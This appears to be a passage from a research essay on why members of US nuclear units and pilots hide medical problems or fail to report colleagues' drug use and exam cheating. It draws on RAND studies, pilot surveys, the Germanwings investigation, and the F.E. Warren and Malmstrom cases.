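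Worries about privacy are also common across the services and would exist without any nuclear programme. Another RAND study (2014) started from the observation that many service members with symptoms do not regularly seek the care they need, and its researchers suspected that stigma was one reason. Task & Purpose, a military news site, reports RAND research finding that more than half of troops who consider seeking treatment fear that their records would reach promotion boards, future civilian employers or medical insurers.

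Still, the programme probably adds to them, because it takes away a choice that other airmen have. Karns cites an anonymous review of more than 1,000 Air Force mental-health records from 2006, in which about 89% of patients had not told their chain of command. A nuclear airman has to report any treatment that may affect reliability. The 445th Airlift Wing's *P.T.S.D*, an article meant to encourage airmen to get treatment, says that a new psychiatric drug commonly leads to a temporary medical profile. The commander sees the profile but not the diagnosis. For airmen in the reliability programme, the profile may include a recommendation for suspension.

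When members skip eye exams and dental work because a visit means suspension, the programme itself is a more likely cause than stigma, since few people would think less of an airman for needing glasses. The 2014 reviewers' remarks about trivial conditions are therefore better evidence of the programme's effect than a missed therapy session would be, even though the health risks are smaller.

Distance and working hours could also account for some of the missed appointments. The missile bases are remote, and Minot in North Dakota is an eight-hour drive from Minneapolis, the closest major city. Hardison and colleagues found that shift workers struggled to reach medical services that opened only during normal working hours. But the programme may have added to these problems too. Medical staff told the researchers that its paperwork put health workers at these bases under a great deal of stress,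 which presumably left them less time for patients. Anyone the base clinic could not treat had to go to town for care, which at that time usually meant a suspension.

None of this research isolates fear of decertification. A study could do so by comparing certified and uncertified people who have similar symptoms and work at the same base. RAND's groups included a possible comparison group, the cooks and facility managers at the missile sites, who lived under much the same conditions but were not in the programme. But there were only 15 of them, and nobody asked either group about avoiding care. A simpler method is to ask people directly whether they have avoided care and which consequence they feared, much as researchers have done with pilots.

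Even then, people may not be able to separate their reasons. In Edwards Air Force Base's *The Weight of the Rucksack*, an airman describes avoiding mental-health support while serving under the Air Force's rules for carrying firearms, which resemble the PRP. The airman did not want to let the team down, but had also seen that colleagues who went to mental health did not always come back to the unit, where others came to see them as a burden on staffing. The account shows both loyalty and fear of permanent removal, although the airman names loyalty first. These events preceded a deployment that coincided with the US strike on the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani in January 2020, so the pressure persisted after the 2014 reforms, at least for this airman.

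### Claiming stress to escape duty

Some nuclear personnel sought the suspension that others were trying to avoid. According to the Department of Defense reviewers, anyone who wanted to get out of alert duty, a watch or a security shift could claim to be "stressed", and the commander would suspend them. People could "play the card" during technical training, to avoid a nuclear assignment, or after arriving at a unit. The reviewers blamed this partly on commanders who feared the consequences of using their own judgement.

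Many of RAND's participants told similar stories about people who got out of an assignment to a missile base by saying something they knew would disqualify them. One participant claimed that people would deliberately drop a couch on their own foot. As with avoided care, there are no counts of these cases, and a resentful colleague may misjudge whether an injury was an accident.

The questionnaires suggest why decertification might appeal to some people as a way out of their job, if they were willing to accept the mark on their record. On the five-point scale, missile operators averaged only 2.4 for enjoying their job, and junior security forces averaged 2.6. Both groups averaged about 4 for wanting a different job in the Air Force, and their average scores indicated burnout.

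Suspension figures are hard to interpret because a unit with many suspensions might have honest members, a strict commander or a number of people who want time off. It could also have plenty of hidden illness, since one member's false claim doesn't persuade another to see a doctor. Hardison and colleagues suggest that the two problems may make each other worse. If people regularly lose days off because of suspensions, more of them may use the programme to get time off themselves.

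Some of the people accused of claiming problems to get out of work may have been telling the truth. Commanders and monitors worried most about stress, and a burnt-out operator who admits to it is doing what operators are supposed to do under the programme. Colleagues who have to work the extra shift can't easily tell that operator from someone who wants a free weekend. If they resent both equally, people with real problems have a reason to hide them.

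Attempts to discourage false claims can also deter people from seeking care. Hardison and colleagues thought it seemed reasonable to give suspended people unpleasant work so that fewer would abuse the system, but they recognised that this could also deter people with genuine problems. It may even deter them more than it deters people making false claims. Someone desperate to avoid a winter night guarding a missile silo might accept a few days of cleaning bathrooms instead. A conscientious airman with a pain in his side would rather be at work anyway, and the prospect of cleaning bathrooms gives him another reason to wait and see if the pain goes away.

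## Pilots: the same fear, measured

Like nuclear personnel, pilots may work only while an authority considers them medically fit. Civil pilots in the United States need a medical certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and military pilots need clearance from their service. Both groups must disclose health problems that could ground them. Researchers have asked thousands of pilots whether fear of being grounded ever led them to avoid medical care or hide a problem. RAND's questionnaires for nuclear personnel did not include this question.

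### What the surveys asked and found

William Hoffman, a US Air Force neurologist, and his colleagues surveyed US pilots online from November 2019 to August 2021. Bongers (2025), who repeated the survey in New Zealand for the thesis *Healthcare Avoidance and Stress Risks in the New Zealand Population of Pilots*, reports that they recruited participants through social media groups, airlines, aviation universities and military flight surgeons. The US results cover 3,765 pilots, about 0.5% of the country's total.

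The researchers asked whether, for fear of losing their medical status, pilots had ever:

- sought informal medical advice from someone other than their usual provider
- flown with a symptom they thought a doctor should evaluate
- taken a prescription drug without disclosing it
- misrepresented or withheld information on a written health questionnaire

The study counted pilots as having avoided care if they answered yes to at least one question, and 56% met that standard. One quiet talk with a doctor friend ten years ago therefore counts the same as years of hiding a heart condition. The answers on concealment are more informative. Practical Neurology's *Airline Pilots May Hide Medical Problems According to New Research Study* (2023) reports that 26.8% had misrepresented or withheld information and 7% had not disclosed a prescription drug.

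Hoffman, Aden and colleagues (2023) analysed the 264 military pilots in the sample separately in *Self-Reported Health Care Avoidance Behavior in U.S. Military Pilots* and found higher rates. Most of the rates in New Zealand, where respondents included some air traffic controllers, were higher still, although a smaller share of respondents there had sought informal care.

| Behaviour, ever | US military pilots (264) | New Zealand pilots and controllers (371) |
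|---|---|---|
| Sought informal care | 55.5% | 48.2% |
| Flew or worked with a symptom that needed evaluation | 33.7% | 49.9% |
| Took an undisclosed prescription drug | 11.4% | 12.4% |
| Misrepresented or withheld information | 42.5% | 51.8% |
| At least one of these | 72% | 75.5% |

Bongers added a question about mental health. Of the New Zealand respondents, 36.4% had considered seeing a counsellor, psychologist or similar professional but did not go for fear of losing their medical status. Hoffman says in *Breaking the silence* (Braman, 2025) that pilots also avoid care for everything from back pain to high blood pressure.

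Pilots whose income depended on flying seem to have avoided care more often. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports rates of 66% among civilian pilots who flew for pay and 44% among those who did not. These figures imply an overall rate slightly below 56%, so the gap is approximate. Age could explain some of the gap, since younger pilots hid more and professional pilots may be younger than hobbyists.

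A survey of cabin crew also suggests that the threat of losing wages may be enough to keep people from a doctor, with or without a government certificate at stake. Flight attendants must meet their airline's fitness standards, and they can lose work and pay if they are ill. *US flight attendant healthcare avoidance behavior* (Miranda, Hoppes and colleagues, 2026) found that 66% of 2,553 flight attendants had avoided care in at least one of four ways. That is well above the 56% for all pilots, but about the same as the rate for civilian pilots who fly for pay.

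### How far a volunteer sample can mislead

Everyone in these surveys chose to take part, which could bias the results in either direction. Pilots who have hidden an illness or resent the medical rules may be more likely to answer an advertisement for a study on the subject. But pilots who distrust doctors may ignore an invitation from a flight surgeon, and those who have lied on an official form may be wary of even an anonymous one.

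The table shows what the true share of pilots with each behaviour would be if those pilots were more or less likely than others to answer.

| Likelihood of answering, compared with other pilots | All US pilots: avoided care | Military pilots: avoided care | Military pilots: withheld information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as likely | 72% | 84% | 60% |
| Equally likely (the survey results) | 56% | 72% | 42.5% |
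| Twice as likely | 39% | 56% | 27% |
| Five times as likely | 20% | 34% | 13% |

Fewer than one US pilot in 200 took part, so a fivefold difference is possible. Even then, about one military pilot in eight would have withheld medical information. The surveys are good evidence that withholding is common, but they can't establish whether most pilots do it.

Similar results elsewhere add less support than they seem to. *Multinational comparison study of aircraft pilot healthcare avoidance behaviour* gives an avoidance rate of 55% for 1,405 Canadian pilots, almost the same as the US rate, but they too were volunteers answering an online survey. The surveys also covered different mixes of pilots. Nearly two-thirds of the US sample flew in general aviation, which is mostly private flying, whereas about two-thirds of Bongers's respondents worked for airlines. The pilots' union ALPA warned its members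 in *Embracing the Principles of Preventative Medicine* (2023) that the US findings don't specifically describe airline pilots.

Accident records don't depend on volunteers. *Duty of Notification and Aviation Safety* examines fatal US general aviation accidents in 2015 and links about 5% of them to health problems the pilot had not reported. This is probably an underestimate, because an investigation after a death can miss a drug's partial effect on performance. The study can't show why the pilots kept quiet.

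### What happens to aviators who get treatment

The outcome pilots fear is much less common than their behaviour might suggest, at least in the US Navy. Chee and De Cecchis (2017), in *Sensitive Employment Evaluations*, found that over 93% of naval aviation personnel who received mental-health care also received a medical recommendation to return to flying. They cite research in which 98% of the civilian aviators studied got approval to return.

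Unlike the nuclear programme's decertification rates, these figures show what happened to people who sought care. They leave out those who stayed away, whose conditions may have been more serious. The Navy's rules at the time gave some of them a strong reason to stay away. *Navy Changes Policy on Psychotropic Medications and Aviation* (2019), by the same two officers, explains that psychiatric medication disqualified naval aviators until November 2018. A naval pilot who expected to need an antidepressant for years could take little comfort from a 93% return rate among colleagues, many of whom may have needed only counselling.

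Other services have been less lenient. Over five years, the US Army granted waivers in about 55% of cases involving aviation personnel with common mental disorders, and suspended or disqualified the rest. The result may also depend on the clinician. *Mission Monday Mission Readiness Through Specialized Training* (Hernandez, 2025) describes Navy research in which physicians and psychologists with aeromedical training returned twice as many aviators to flying as those without it. If that compares rates, the clinicians without the training returned at most half their patients.

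Even an aviator who believed the 93% figure might stay silent. Someone with 20 working years ahead and a 7% chance of never flying again stands to lose 1.4 years of flying on average. Aviators who return may also wait a long time. The Air Force used to require at least six months of stability after treatment for trauma-related conditions before it would consider an aviator fit to fly. Publishing the return rate would help people who think treatment always ends a career, but it wouldn't shorten the wait.

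Distrust may make such figures less persuasive. In a 2019 survey of 173 Air Force pilots, described in Air & Space Forces Magazine, only 44% felt comfortable discussing a major medical concern with a flight surgeon, and 74% felt they needed to withhold major information that might disqualify them.

### The Germanwings crash

On 24 March 2015 Andreas Lubitz, the co-pilot of a Germanwings flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the plane into a mountainside in the French Alps. All 150 people on board died. *Accident to the Airbus A320-211 registered D-AIPX and operated by Germanwings*, by France's air accident investigators, the BEA, examines why he was still flying.

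Lubitz had already lost his medical certificate once, in 2009, when Lufthansa's medical centre declined to renew it during his training because he had depression and was taking medication for it. He got a new certificate that July under a waiver, an exemption with special conditions, and renewed it every year. At these renewals, examiners judged his mental state by talking to him and observing his behaviour, without sending him to a specialist, according to BEA's *D-AIPX Final Report Presentation* (2016).

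He began seeing doctors again in December 2014 about his vision and trouble sleeping, and by February he was taking antidepressants and sleeping medication. Two weeks before the crash, a physician recommended hospital treatment for possible psychosis, according to FLYING Magazine's *Germanwings Final Report Released*. Doctors also gave him several sick notes. He gave some to the airline, withheld others and flew on days when doctors had declared him unfit to work.

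The BEA concluded that self-reporting had failed and named three factors that may have contributed. One was Lubitz's "probable fear" of losing his right to fly. According to The Independent, he knew that reporting his condition would end his waiver. Another was the financial loss he could face. The BEA found that he had borrowed about €41,000 for his training. If he became permanently unfit to fly, insurance would have paid him €58,799, which would have covered the original loan and left about €18,000 to replace the income from the rest of his career. He had no other insurance against lost income, and he wrote in an email that December that his waiver was making it hard to get any.

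The third factor concerned his doctors, none of whom told the airline or the authorities, though some knew he was a pilot. German rules did not make clear when a threat to public safety outweighed a patient's right to confidentiality.

The investigators could only infer Lubitz's motive, and he may have been too ill to weigh consequences in the way the earlier inequality assumes. The case is also a poor example of avoiding care, since he saw one doctor after another but avoided telling his employer. Milder consequences for grounded pilots might have persuaded him to report his illness, but a doctor's call to the airline could have stopped him from flying regardless of what he feared.

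The BEA recommended addressing both problems, but the two efforts can conflict. If pilots know that a doctor may report them, some who would have hidden a diagnosis will avoid getting one. Better protection for their income would reduce that risk. The BEA looked to the French nuclear industry as an example, which, as The Regulatory Review explains, offers employees found unfit another job at the same salary.

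### Changes to the medical rules

The current US reforms followed another incident in a cockpit. In October 2023 an off-duty airline pilot, riding as a passenger in the cockpit of an Alaska Airlines flight, tried to shut down the engines. He had been depressed for six years and, Bongers reports, had decided not to seek care partly because he feared for his career. The FAA set up a committee on mental health the next month.

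According to *Air Force physician committed to pilot advocacy* (Patterson, 2024), the committee's April 2024 report contains 24 recommendations. One would end the requirement for pilots and controllers to tell the FAA when they see a therapist. Others would make it easier to fly while taking medication. The FAA added three drugs in April to its list of antidepressants that pilots may be allowed to take, but in December it was still reviewing the recommendations.

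Congress has since tried to speed this up. On 25 September 2026 the Senate unanimously passed the John A. Hauser Mental Health in Aviation Act, named after a student pilot who died by suicide. The bill would carry out other recommendations from the committee, speed up medical approvals and give the FAA's medical office more money (Daleo, 2026, *U.S. Senate Passes Aviation Mental Health Legislation*). A second bill passed the same day would require a clear list of medicines that are safe for pilots. The vote alone did not change any rules. Under the Hauser bill, the FAA would have 18 months to update its regulations (Skeete, *John A. Hauser Mental Health in Aviation Act*).

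Some authorities have changed how much a pilot must disclose, or how soon. Bongers describes a US Air Force policy that lets pilots who are in treatment and fully able to do their jobs stay on flying status for 60 days without a lengthy waiver. New Zealand and Australia are developing a "Safe Haven" scheme, in which a pilot would disclose a problem to a designated medical examiner. The examiner could decide cases that met certain criteria without the pilot going directly to the regulator.

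*Mental health of airline pilots in France*, a survey of 1,220 pilots, gives some idea of what such protection might achieve. Of these pilots, 28% did not want to tell their medical examiner about psychological symptoms for fear of losing their certificate, and 54% were willing to report symptoms if a procedure guaranteed no effect on their careers. The pilots were predicting their own behavior and might act differently once they had a diagnosis. Hoffman's US survey closed before the recent FAA changes, so repeating it would be a better test of whether those changes have made pilots more open.

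### How far the figures apply to nuclear duty

Some of the military pilots in Hoffman's sample may have been in the PRP, since bomber pilots hold critical positions, but the survey did not record branch of service, so they cannot be identified. The 72% figure is a poor estimate for everyone else in the programme, with some reasons to think it too high and others to think it too low.

A civil pilot's examiner depends heavily on what the pilot declares, so Lubitz could hide his sick notes. PRP medical staff check members' records themselves, so we expect fewer nuclear personnel than pilots to succeed in hiding a known condition. But the same scrutiny gives a member with an undiagnosed problem more reason to avoid doctors altogether, as some of RAND's participants did.

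Many pilots have spent years and a lot of money to get a job they want, while missile operators told RAND that they did not much enjoy theirs. Permanently losing nuclear duty would probably hurt many operators less than losing a flying career would hurt those pilots. But when the 2014 reviewers visited, nuclear units suspended people even for eye exams and routine dental work, so their members came off duty for medical visits more often than pilots did.

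Hoffman asked whether pilots had *ever* avoided care, and some respondents had been flying for decades. A 24-year-old on a first missile assignment has also had far less time to do so, even if the pressure is just as strong.

The pilot surveys strongly suggest that avoidance in the nuclear force goes beyond a few anecdotes, but they can't measure how common it is there. *The Ecology of Medical Care Among Israeli Military Aviators* (2016) describes a method that could. For a year from November 2012, the Israeli Air Force gave every aviator an anonymous questionnaire on symptoms and medical visits at the compulsory annual check-up. Handing out a similar form at the PRP's annual drug test, with Hoffman's four questions added, would reach members who would never answer an advertisement.

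## Drug use and exam cheating that colleagues did not report

Members of the PRP must report their colleagues' problems as well as their own. The certifying official should therefore learn about a drug user who would never confess, as long as somebody who knows about him speaks up. On several occasions, however, groups of nuclear personnel hid illegal drug use or cheating for months or years. These cases suggest why colleagues stay silent, but they don't show how often it happens, because a successful peer report may lead to a suspension that the public never hears about.

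### The LSD ring at F.E. Warren

F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming operates a third of the US land-based missiles. From spring 2015 to early 2016 a group of junior airmen there took LSD and supplied it to one another. Most of them served in two squadrons that guard the base's nuclear weapons. The Associated Press obtained transcripts of seven courts-martial, and CBS News published the AP's full 2018 account as *Security Troops At Nuclear Missile Base Took LSD*.

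The airmen used LSD off duty, on the base and elsewhere, and some also took cocaine and ecstasy. Airman First Class Nickolos Harris, the alleged leader, admitted taking LSD eight times and giving it to fellow airmen at parties in Denver and elsewhere. The Air Force disciplined 14 airmen, and courts-martial convicted six of them of using LSD, distributing it or both. Two other airmen were acquitted, and three other suspects were never charged. Nobody accused the airmen of taking drugs on duty, but one of them, Kyle Morrison, acknowledged that he could not have responded to a nuclear security emergency while on LSD.

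Routine drug tests could not have caught them taking LSD. The Pentagon had dropped it from the standard tests in December 2006, after finding only four positive samples among 2.1 million in three years. So few positives could mean that hardly anyone in the armed forces took LSD, or that the test missed most of those who did. Once the testing stopped, discovery depended largely on someone talking or making a mistake. Harris seems to have understood this. At a gathering in a Cheyenne apartment in late 2015, he gave newcomers rules, the first of which was "No social media at all."

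Many of the people who knew most about the ring had taken part in it, so they could hardly report it without exposing themselves. Fear of prosecution explains their silence best, and losing certification would have been a minor worry by comparison. Harris got 12 months in jail. Another airman, who fled to Mexico as investigators closed in, got 13 months for desertion and drug offences.

Friendship may have helped keep the group quiet, but Morrison confessed when investigators summoned him in March 2016, then became an informant. The court records contain no evidence that anyone stayed silent to spare colleagues extra shifts.

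### How the ring came to light

The Associated Press reports that a Snapchat video one member posted of himself smoking marijuana led investigators to the group. General Robin Rand, who led the command in charge of the missiles, gave a different explanation in March 2016. He said that an airman had told his chain of command he suspected another airman of drug activity, according to Air Force Times' *14 airmen at Wyoming nuke base probed for drug use* (2016). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F.E. Warren Cops Investigated for Drug Activity* adds that the airman who came forward belonged to the same security forces group and had heard about the alleged drug use.

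Both accounts could be true, since a colleague may have seen the video and reported it. If Rand was right, peer reporting partly worked, but only after Harris had been distributing LSD for most of a year. The airman in Rand's account had only a suspicion, so he was probably outside the ring and had no offence of his own to hide. Speaking up would then have been much less risky for him than for anyone who had been at the parties.

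### The cost of admitting earlier drug use

Morrison testified that he had taken LSD in high school, which could have kept him out of the Air Force. He said his recruiter told him to lie about it and called such lies "normal". This is one defendant's account, and he had a reason to shift some of the blame. Still, a recruit bound for nuclear duty had good reason to follow such advice.

LSD can cause flashbacks, so any past use of it requires decertification. The Center for Public Integrity's *Air Force seeks less perfection in its nuclear missile corps*, published before the ring formed, already listed hallucinogen use among the grounds for permanent removal. An airman who confessed would therefore lose his certification just as surely as one who was caught. In Kaplow and Shavell's terms, confessing brings no reduction in the sanction, so anyone who thinks he might escape discovery does better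 to say nothing.

The ban may still be sensible if LSD can impair a guard years after use, but the programme then can't rely on guards to volunteer that they have taken it.

In 1992 Congress's audit office examined the records of 54 certified people at one base and found that six had used drugs before joining, mostly marijuana. The programme's marijuana rules were different then and allowed up to six experimental uses, so those people could admit to limited use without losing their jobs. Anyone who had used it more than six times had a good reason to underreport.

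Military prosecutors did reward cooperation. The Air Force said that Morrison's work as an informant yielded admissible evidence against ten other airmen. Under a pretrial agreement, he avoided a punitive discharge and received five months' confinement, 15 days of hard labour and a $5,200 loss of pay. He had little left to hide by then, so the agreement does not show that a similar offer would have persuaded him to come forward a year earlier.

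### New rules for nuclear guards

In February 2016, a month before the investigation became public, the Air Force finished moving its nuclear security forces from the PRP to the Arming and Use of Force scheme. Most of the ring's drug use therefore took place under the PRP. The 2014 reviews had found it redundant to hold guards to two sets of standards. Air Force officials also told GAO that too few people met both, which left units short of guards.

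The newer scheme still requires peers and supervisors to watch for problems, but removal can now have worse consequences for a guard. Every member of the Air Force security forces has to meet its standards, at both nuclear and ordinary bases. Those who don't qualify must retrain for another job or leave the service. Reporting a friend in the security forces may therefore end that friend's career in the field, whereas before, the friend might have moved to guarding an ordinary base.

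During the changeover, the Air Force reviewed 3,167 security staff whom the PRP had decertified or turned down, and found that 2,628 of them, about five in six, could regain eligibility. That might reassure some people about the consequences of a report. But the figures combine people with healed injuries and people with more serious problems, and anyone with a history of LSD use would probably have been among the 539 who remained ineligible.

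### Drug use in Army missile units

Drugs were in the missile fields long before the Warren ring. Bruce Blair, who served in Malmstrom Air Force Base's launch capsules in the early 1970s, told the Center for Public Integrity that he used to listen to guards on the radio discussing where marijuana was hidden near the silos. On his last day on alert in 1974, security officers with dogs searched the quarters above him and caught the cook, the security chief and the facility manager. The base says it has no records that old.

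Abrams (1986), in *Sources of Human Instability in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*, reports that investigators for a House subcommittee identified four marijuana dealers in an Army nuclear missile battalion in 1982. An Army husband and wife ran the business and said that 125 other people in the unit were users. Twenty-three of these users were in the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP), and they stayed in it because nobody had hard evidence to deny them security clearances.

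The figure of 125 comes from two dealers, who knew their customers but may have exaggerated. Even if the true number was half that, more than 60 people had a personal reason to keep quiet. Drug use was also common enough at the time that many witnesses may not have thought it worth reporting. In a 1980 Defense Department survey of over 15,000 military personnel, nearly 40% of those aged 18 to 25 had used drugs in the previous month.

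Fear of prosecution and loyalty could each explain why the users kept silent, and Abrams gives no testimony that would distinguish the two. Silence was only part of the failure, because the 23 certified soldiers kept their positions even after the dealers had talked. A soldier who had reported one of them earlier would have added another accusation without proof, and might reasonably have expected nothing to come of it. A commander today could act on an unproven report more easily, because losing confidence in a soldier is enough reason to decertify him.

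At another Army missile site, a subordinate did speak up and asked the company commander to set up a drug detection programme. The commander knew he was unlikely to get replacements for any certified soldiers he lost, and he ignored the request for three months. He acted only after some of his soldiers were arrested for possessing drugs.

This case is the clearest example of a staffing shortage leading to silence, and the person who gave in to the pressure was a supervisor. A commander who tests his soldiers and finds ten users is ten people short that week, while not testing leaves him with a full roster and a risk that may never cause harm. Stronger protection for the subordinate would not have helped, since he had already taken the risk of asking.

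### The exam cheating at Malmstrom

Officers who operated the missiles at Malmstrom, in Montana, took three written tests a month, each with about 30 questions. The pass mark was 90%, but the officers felt pressure to score 100% on every test. From as early as November 2011 until November 2013, some of them sent each other answers by phone. These details come from the U.S. Air Force's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014), at which Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson presented the findings of an investigation he had ordered.

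Investigators discovered the cheating by accident while looking into drug use by two officers at a base in California. The officers' messages led them to Malmstrom, where they found test material on missile operators' phones. Four officers were at the centre of the cheating, and Wilson said that three of them were also under investigation for drugs.

The Air Force first implicated 34 officers, then 92, nearly half of the base's missile operators, and took all of them off nuclear duty. The number eventually reached 100. The investigation reviewed 88 cases and confirmed misconduct in 79. Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired* gives this breakdown:

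| What the officer did | Number |
|---|---|
| Received answers | 30 |
| Sent and received answers | 28 |
| Asked for answers and got them | 9 |
| Sent answers | 4 |
| Asked for answers but did not get them | 3 |
| Knew about the cheating and did not report it | 5 |

Investigators identified only five of the 79 as bystanders. Two months earlier, Wilson had thought that roughly 40 of the 92 had cheated and that the rest had probably known and kept quiet, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *92 missileers implicated in cheating scandal*. There were probably more than five bystanders, because the investigators followed phone messages, which are much better evidence against someone who received an answer than against someone who overheard a conversation about it.

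The other 74 could not report the cheating without inviting questions about their own part in it. Still, none of the 79 came forward in those two years. If each had independently had a 5% chance of doing so, the chance that all of them would stay silent was less than 2%. Either almost everyone was extremely unlikely to report it, or something they had in common kept them all quiet.

### Why nobody at Malmstrom spoke up

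Loyalty is the most directly supported explanation for why colleagues did not report. *Organizational Dysfunction in the US Air Force* (Fujii-Takamoto, 2016), an Air University thesis, summarises the investigators' finding that missile squadrons consisted almost entirely of lieutenants and captains, with one or two lieutenant colonels in charge and few majors in between. The junior officers had little contact with their leaders and felt loyal to each other instead. The investigators also suggested that the unofficial rule "never leave a wingman behind" conflicted with the Air Force's official value of "integrity first". In Time's *High Plains Grifters*, a former launch officer said that he felt guilty about cheating, but that he and his friends eventually "joined with the herd in helping each other out."

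Many officers may not have regarded the help as cheating, and so may have seen nothing to report. They worked in pairs underground but took their tests alone, and crew commanders felt pressure to help their less experienced deputies. Instructors at the training base in California had also led some students to expect such help.

Others may have thought a report would be pointless. In the investigators' survey, 60.2% of respondents agreed to some extent that their squadron's leaders knew of improper behaviour, and another 10.4% declined to answer, according to the Observer-Reporter's *Air Force nuclear test cheating related to flawed leadership*. One crew member said that "leadership pretends that cheating is not happening." These answers came after the scandal broke, when junior officers had good reason to spread the blame, and the investigators concluded that no commander knew about the specific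 forms of cheating they uncovered. Even so, a lieutenant who thinks his commander already knows can expect to lose friends by reporting the cheating, without changing anything.

Fear for their careers led officers to cheat. Wilson said that nuclear airmen expected any error to attract high-level attention and perhaps end their careers. High scores also offered officers a way to spend less time in the capsule. The Department of Defense reviewers found that officers who became instructors went from eight alerts a month to two. Most of the officers who cheated could have passed without help. When the Air Force retested its missile crews in January 2014, 97 of the first 100 passed, which Air Force Global Strike Command said was in line with the usual rate.

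It is less clear that fear of decertification kept them quiet. Many wanted to leave the job anyway. In one of the investigators' focus groups, none of the 15 trainees wanted to be a missile operator. They had more reason to fear a disciplinary record, which would follow them into other work. Possible punishments ranged from a letter of counselling to a court-martial. Some officers had texted or received a classified answer and seriously risked prosecution.

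Staffing concerns do little to explain why officers did not report each other. F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *Air Force Global Strike Command taking aggressive action to address crew force* reports that after the Air Force removed the suspects, the remaining operators went from eight alerts a month to ten, even with help from other bases. But an officer who reported one friend in 2012 would not have expected to lose half the crews. With about 200 operators at the base, removing one would have given each of the others roughly one extra alert every two years.

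Wilson then asked every missile crew member at all three bases whether they knew of any compromised tests, and told them that such knowledge would count as potentially disqualifying information. Nobody outside Malmstrom said yes. He took this as evidence that the cheating had not spread, although journalists at the briefing doubted it. Former launch officers told Time that cheating was rampant, and the investigators found similar attitudes toward testing at the other two bases.

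An officer who admitted knowing about cheating would have risked being taken off duty, because the Air Force had just removed 92 officers, including some it suspected only of knowing. We would expect the same answers from a base with no cheating and from one where everybody had decided to keep quiet. Searching phones could have shown which was the case, but Wilson said investigators had followed the evidence and it did not lead to the other bases.

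### Commanders who did not look

The Air Force removed nine of Malmstrom's leaders and accepted the resignation of the base's missile commander, Colonel Robert Stanley. None of them had taken part in the cheating, but Wilson said they had failed to supervise their crews and should have known about it. In his resignation note, Stanley complained that "just one solitary airman" could have alerted his superiors.

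Commanders had little incentive to look for cheating because they used high scores to show their superiors that a unit was ready for inspection, and exposing the cheating would have discredited their own results. The investigators found that leaders demanded high scores "while tacitly condoning" crew members who took care of weaker colleagues, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Report links Air Force cheating to flawed leadership* (2014). Leaders also rarely sat in on the classes, saying they wanted to avoid disrupting them.

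That explanation may be sincere. A commander can fail to find cheating because he trusts his officers, is busy or would rather not know, and the evidence from Malmstrom doesn't show which of these applied. The Army company commander in 1982 is easier to judge, since a subordinate had asked him to look and he knew what he stood to lose.

Firing commanders for what they failed to notice gives their successors a reason to check. It may also discourage a commander who discovers a problem late from reporting it, since he would have to admit how long he had missed it. The Air Force could reduce that risk by treating a commander who reports an old problem in his unit more leniently than one whose unit's problem comes out through a drug inquiry.

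Senior leaders also received outside reassurance in April 2013, while the cheating was under way, when a Pentagon advisory group under the retired general Larry Welch described the nuclear force as professional and disciplined. The Air Force chief of staff told other generals that Welch had found nothing to suggest "a larger, hidden problem", according to *Cheating nuclear force described as 'thoroughly professional' in 2013* (Burns, 2014). The chief of staff's spokeswoman later said that he had read the report as more about organisation than people's attitudes. A force with widespread cheating had looked sound to experienced visitors, much as the hypothetical Unit B would have.

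### The Navy's case at Charleston

The Navy also had a cheating case at Charleston, South Carolina, where sailors train on working reactors for its nuclear-powered ships. The case involved reactor operators rather than people who handle weapons, but Department of Defense reviewers examined it alongside Malmstrom and found the pressures remarkably similar. The exam was part of a qualification that sailors needed to become chief petty officers. They moved their families to Charleston, and some bought homes. They routinely worked 12-hour days and then studied for the exam.

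The reviewers concluded that in both places the results of a test meant to measure competence had come to determine people's careers, but they did not accept this as an excuse. They also noted that the Navy's investigation established facts about the accused but did not examine whether the wider organisation had contributed. The investigation therefore offers much less evidence than the Malmstrom inquiry about why people who knew of cheating might keep quiet. The reviewers asked the Navy for a fuller report, covering similar incidents elsewhere in the fleet.

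### What drug tests find

Random tests find drug users even when their colleagues don't report them. In 1981 a Marine aircraft crashed on the deck of the carrier USS Nimitz, killing 14 people, and autopsies found traces of marijuana in six of the dead deckhands. The Navy then began testing sailors' urine on a large scale. Abrams reports that the share who tested positive for marijuana fell sharply afterwards. Some sailors may just have learned when to stop using it so that they would pass, but a research institute also found that drug use was declining across the armed forces.

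The programme removes drug users, but the share it finds is hard to determine. In 2013 the Air Force's Global Strike Command decertified about 275 members of its security forces, or roughly 4%, according to the Center for Public Integrity. Of these, 31 were decertified over drugs, or about one in 220 of all the command's guards. Federal surveys at the time found recent illicit drug use among 14% to 20% of Americans in their twenties.

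Screening, testing and the threat of jail should make guards much less likely than civilians to use drugs. If only 1.4% of guards did, a tenth of the lower civilian figure, the command would have had about 96 users and removed about a third of them that year. The true share removed could be much higher or lower, because nobody knows how many guards used drugs. The count of removals also doesn't separate cases that began with a test from those that began with a colleague's report.

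F.E. Warren has had more drug cases since the LSD ring, though the public accounts include little about what colleagues knew. In April 2020, *Air Force captain docked pay for having four times the cut-off level* (Roza, 2020) described an officer who tested positive for THC, the main psychoactive substance in marijuana, in a random urine test. The base's legal office did not name him or say whether he had nuclear duties.

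Task & Purpose reports that another incident, involving marijuana and the base's security forces, occurred while General Tim Ray led Global Strike Command. Ray held an unannounced leadership meeting at the base and told sergeants and officers to enforce standards among junior airmen on and off duty. Sergeants and officers are rarely at the parties where junior airmen take drugs, so off-duty enforcement depends largely on what other junior airmen are willing to tell them.

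## How nuclear units report faults in their equipment

Nuclear units must also report faults in their equipment. A maintainer who reports a failed test set has usually done nothing wrong, so these reports give some idea of how openly people report when their own certification is not at stake. Equipment faults are also the closest existing parallel to anomalies in a certified machine-learning system, because in both cases a person has to report what a machine did.

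### From Nucflash to Dull Sword

The U.S. Air Force labels nuclear accidents and faults with code words called flagwords. Its *Weapons Safety Investigations and Reports* (2024) gives each flagword's current definition and its deadline for a first report.

| Flagword | What it covers | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| Nucflash | An event that could create a risk of war, such as the unauthorised launch of a nuclear-capable missile | 24 hours |
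| Broken Arrow | An accident with no risk of war, such as a weapon catching fire or contaminating an area with plutonium | 24 hours |
| Empty Quiver | The loss, theft or seizure of a weapon | 24 hours |
| Bent Spear | A serious incident short of an accident, such as damage to a weapon that requires major rework | 24 hours |
| Dull Sword | A safety deficiency less serious than any of these | 5 days |

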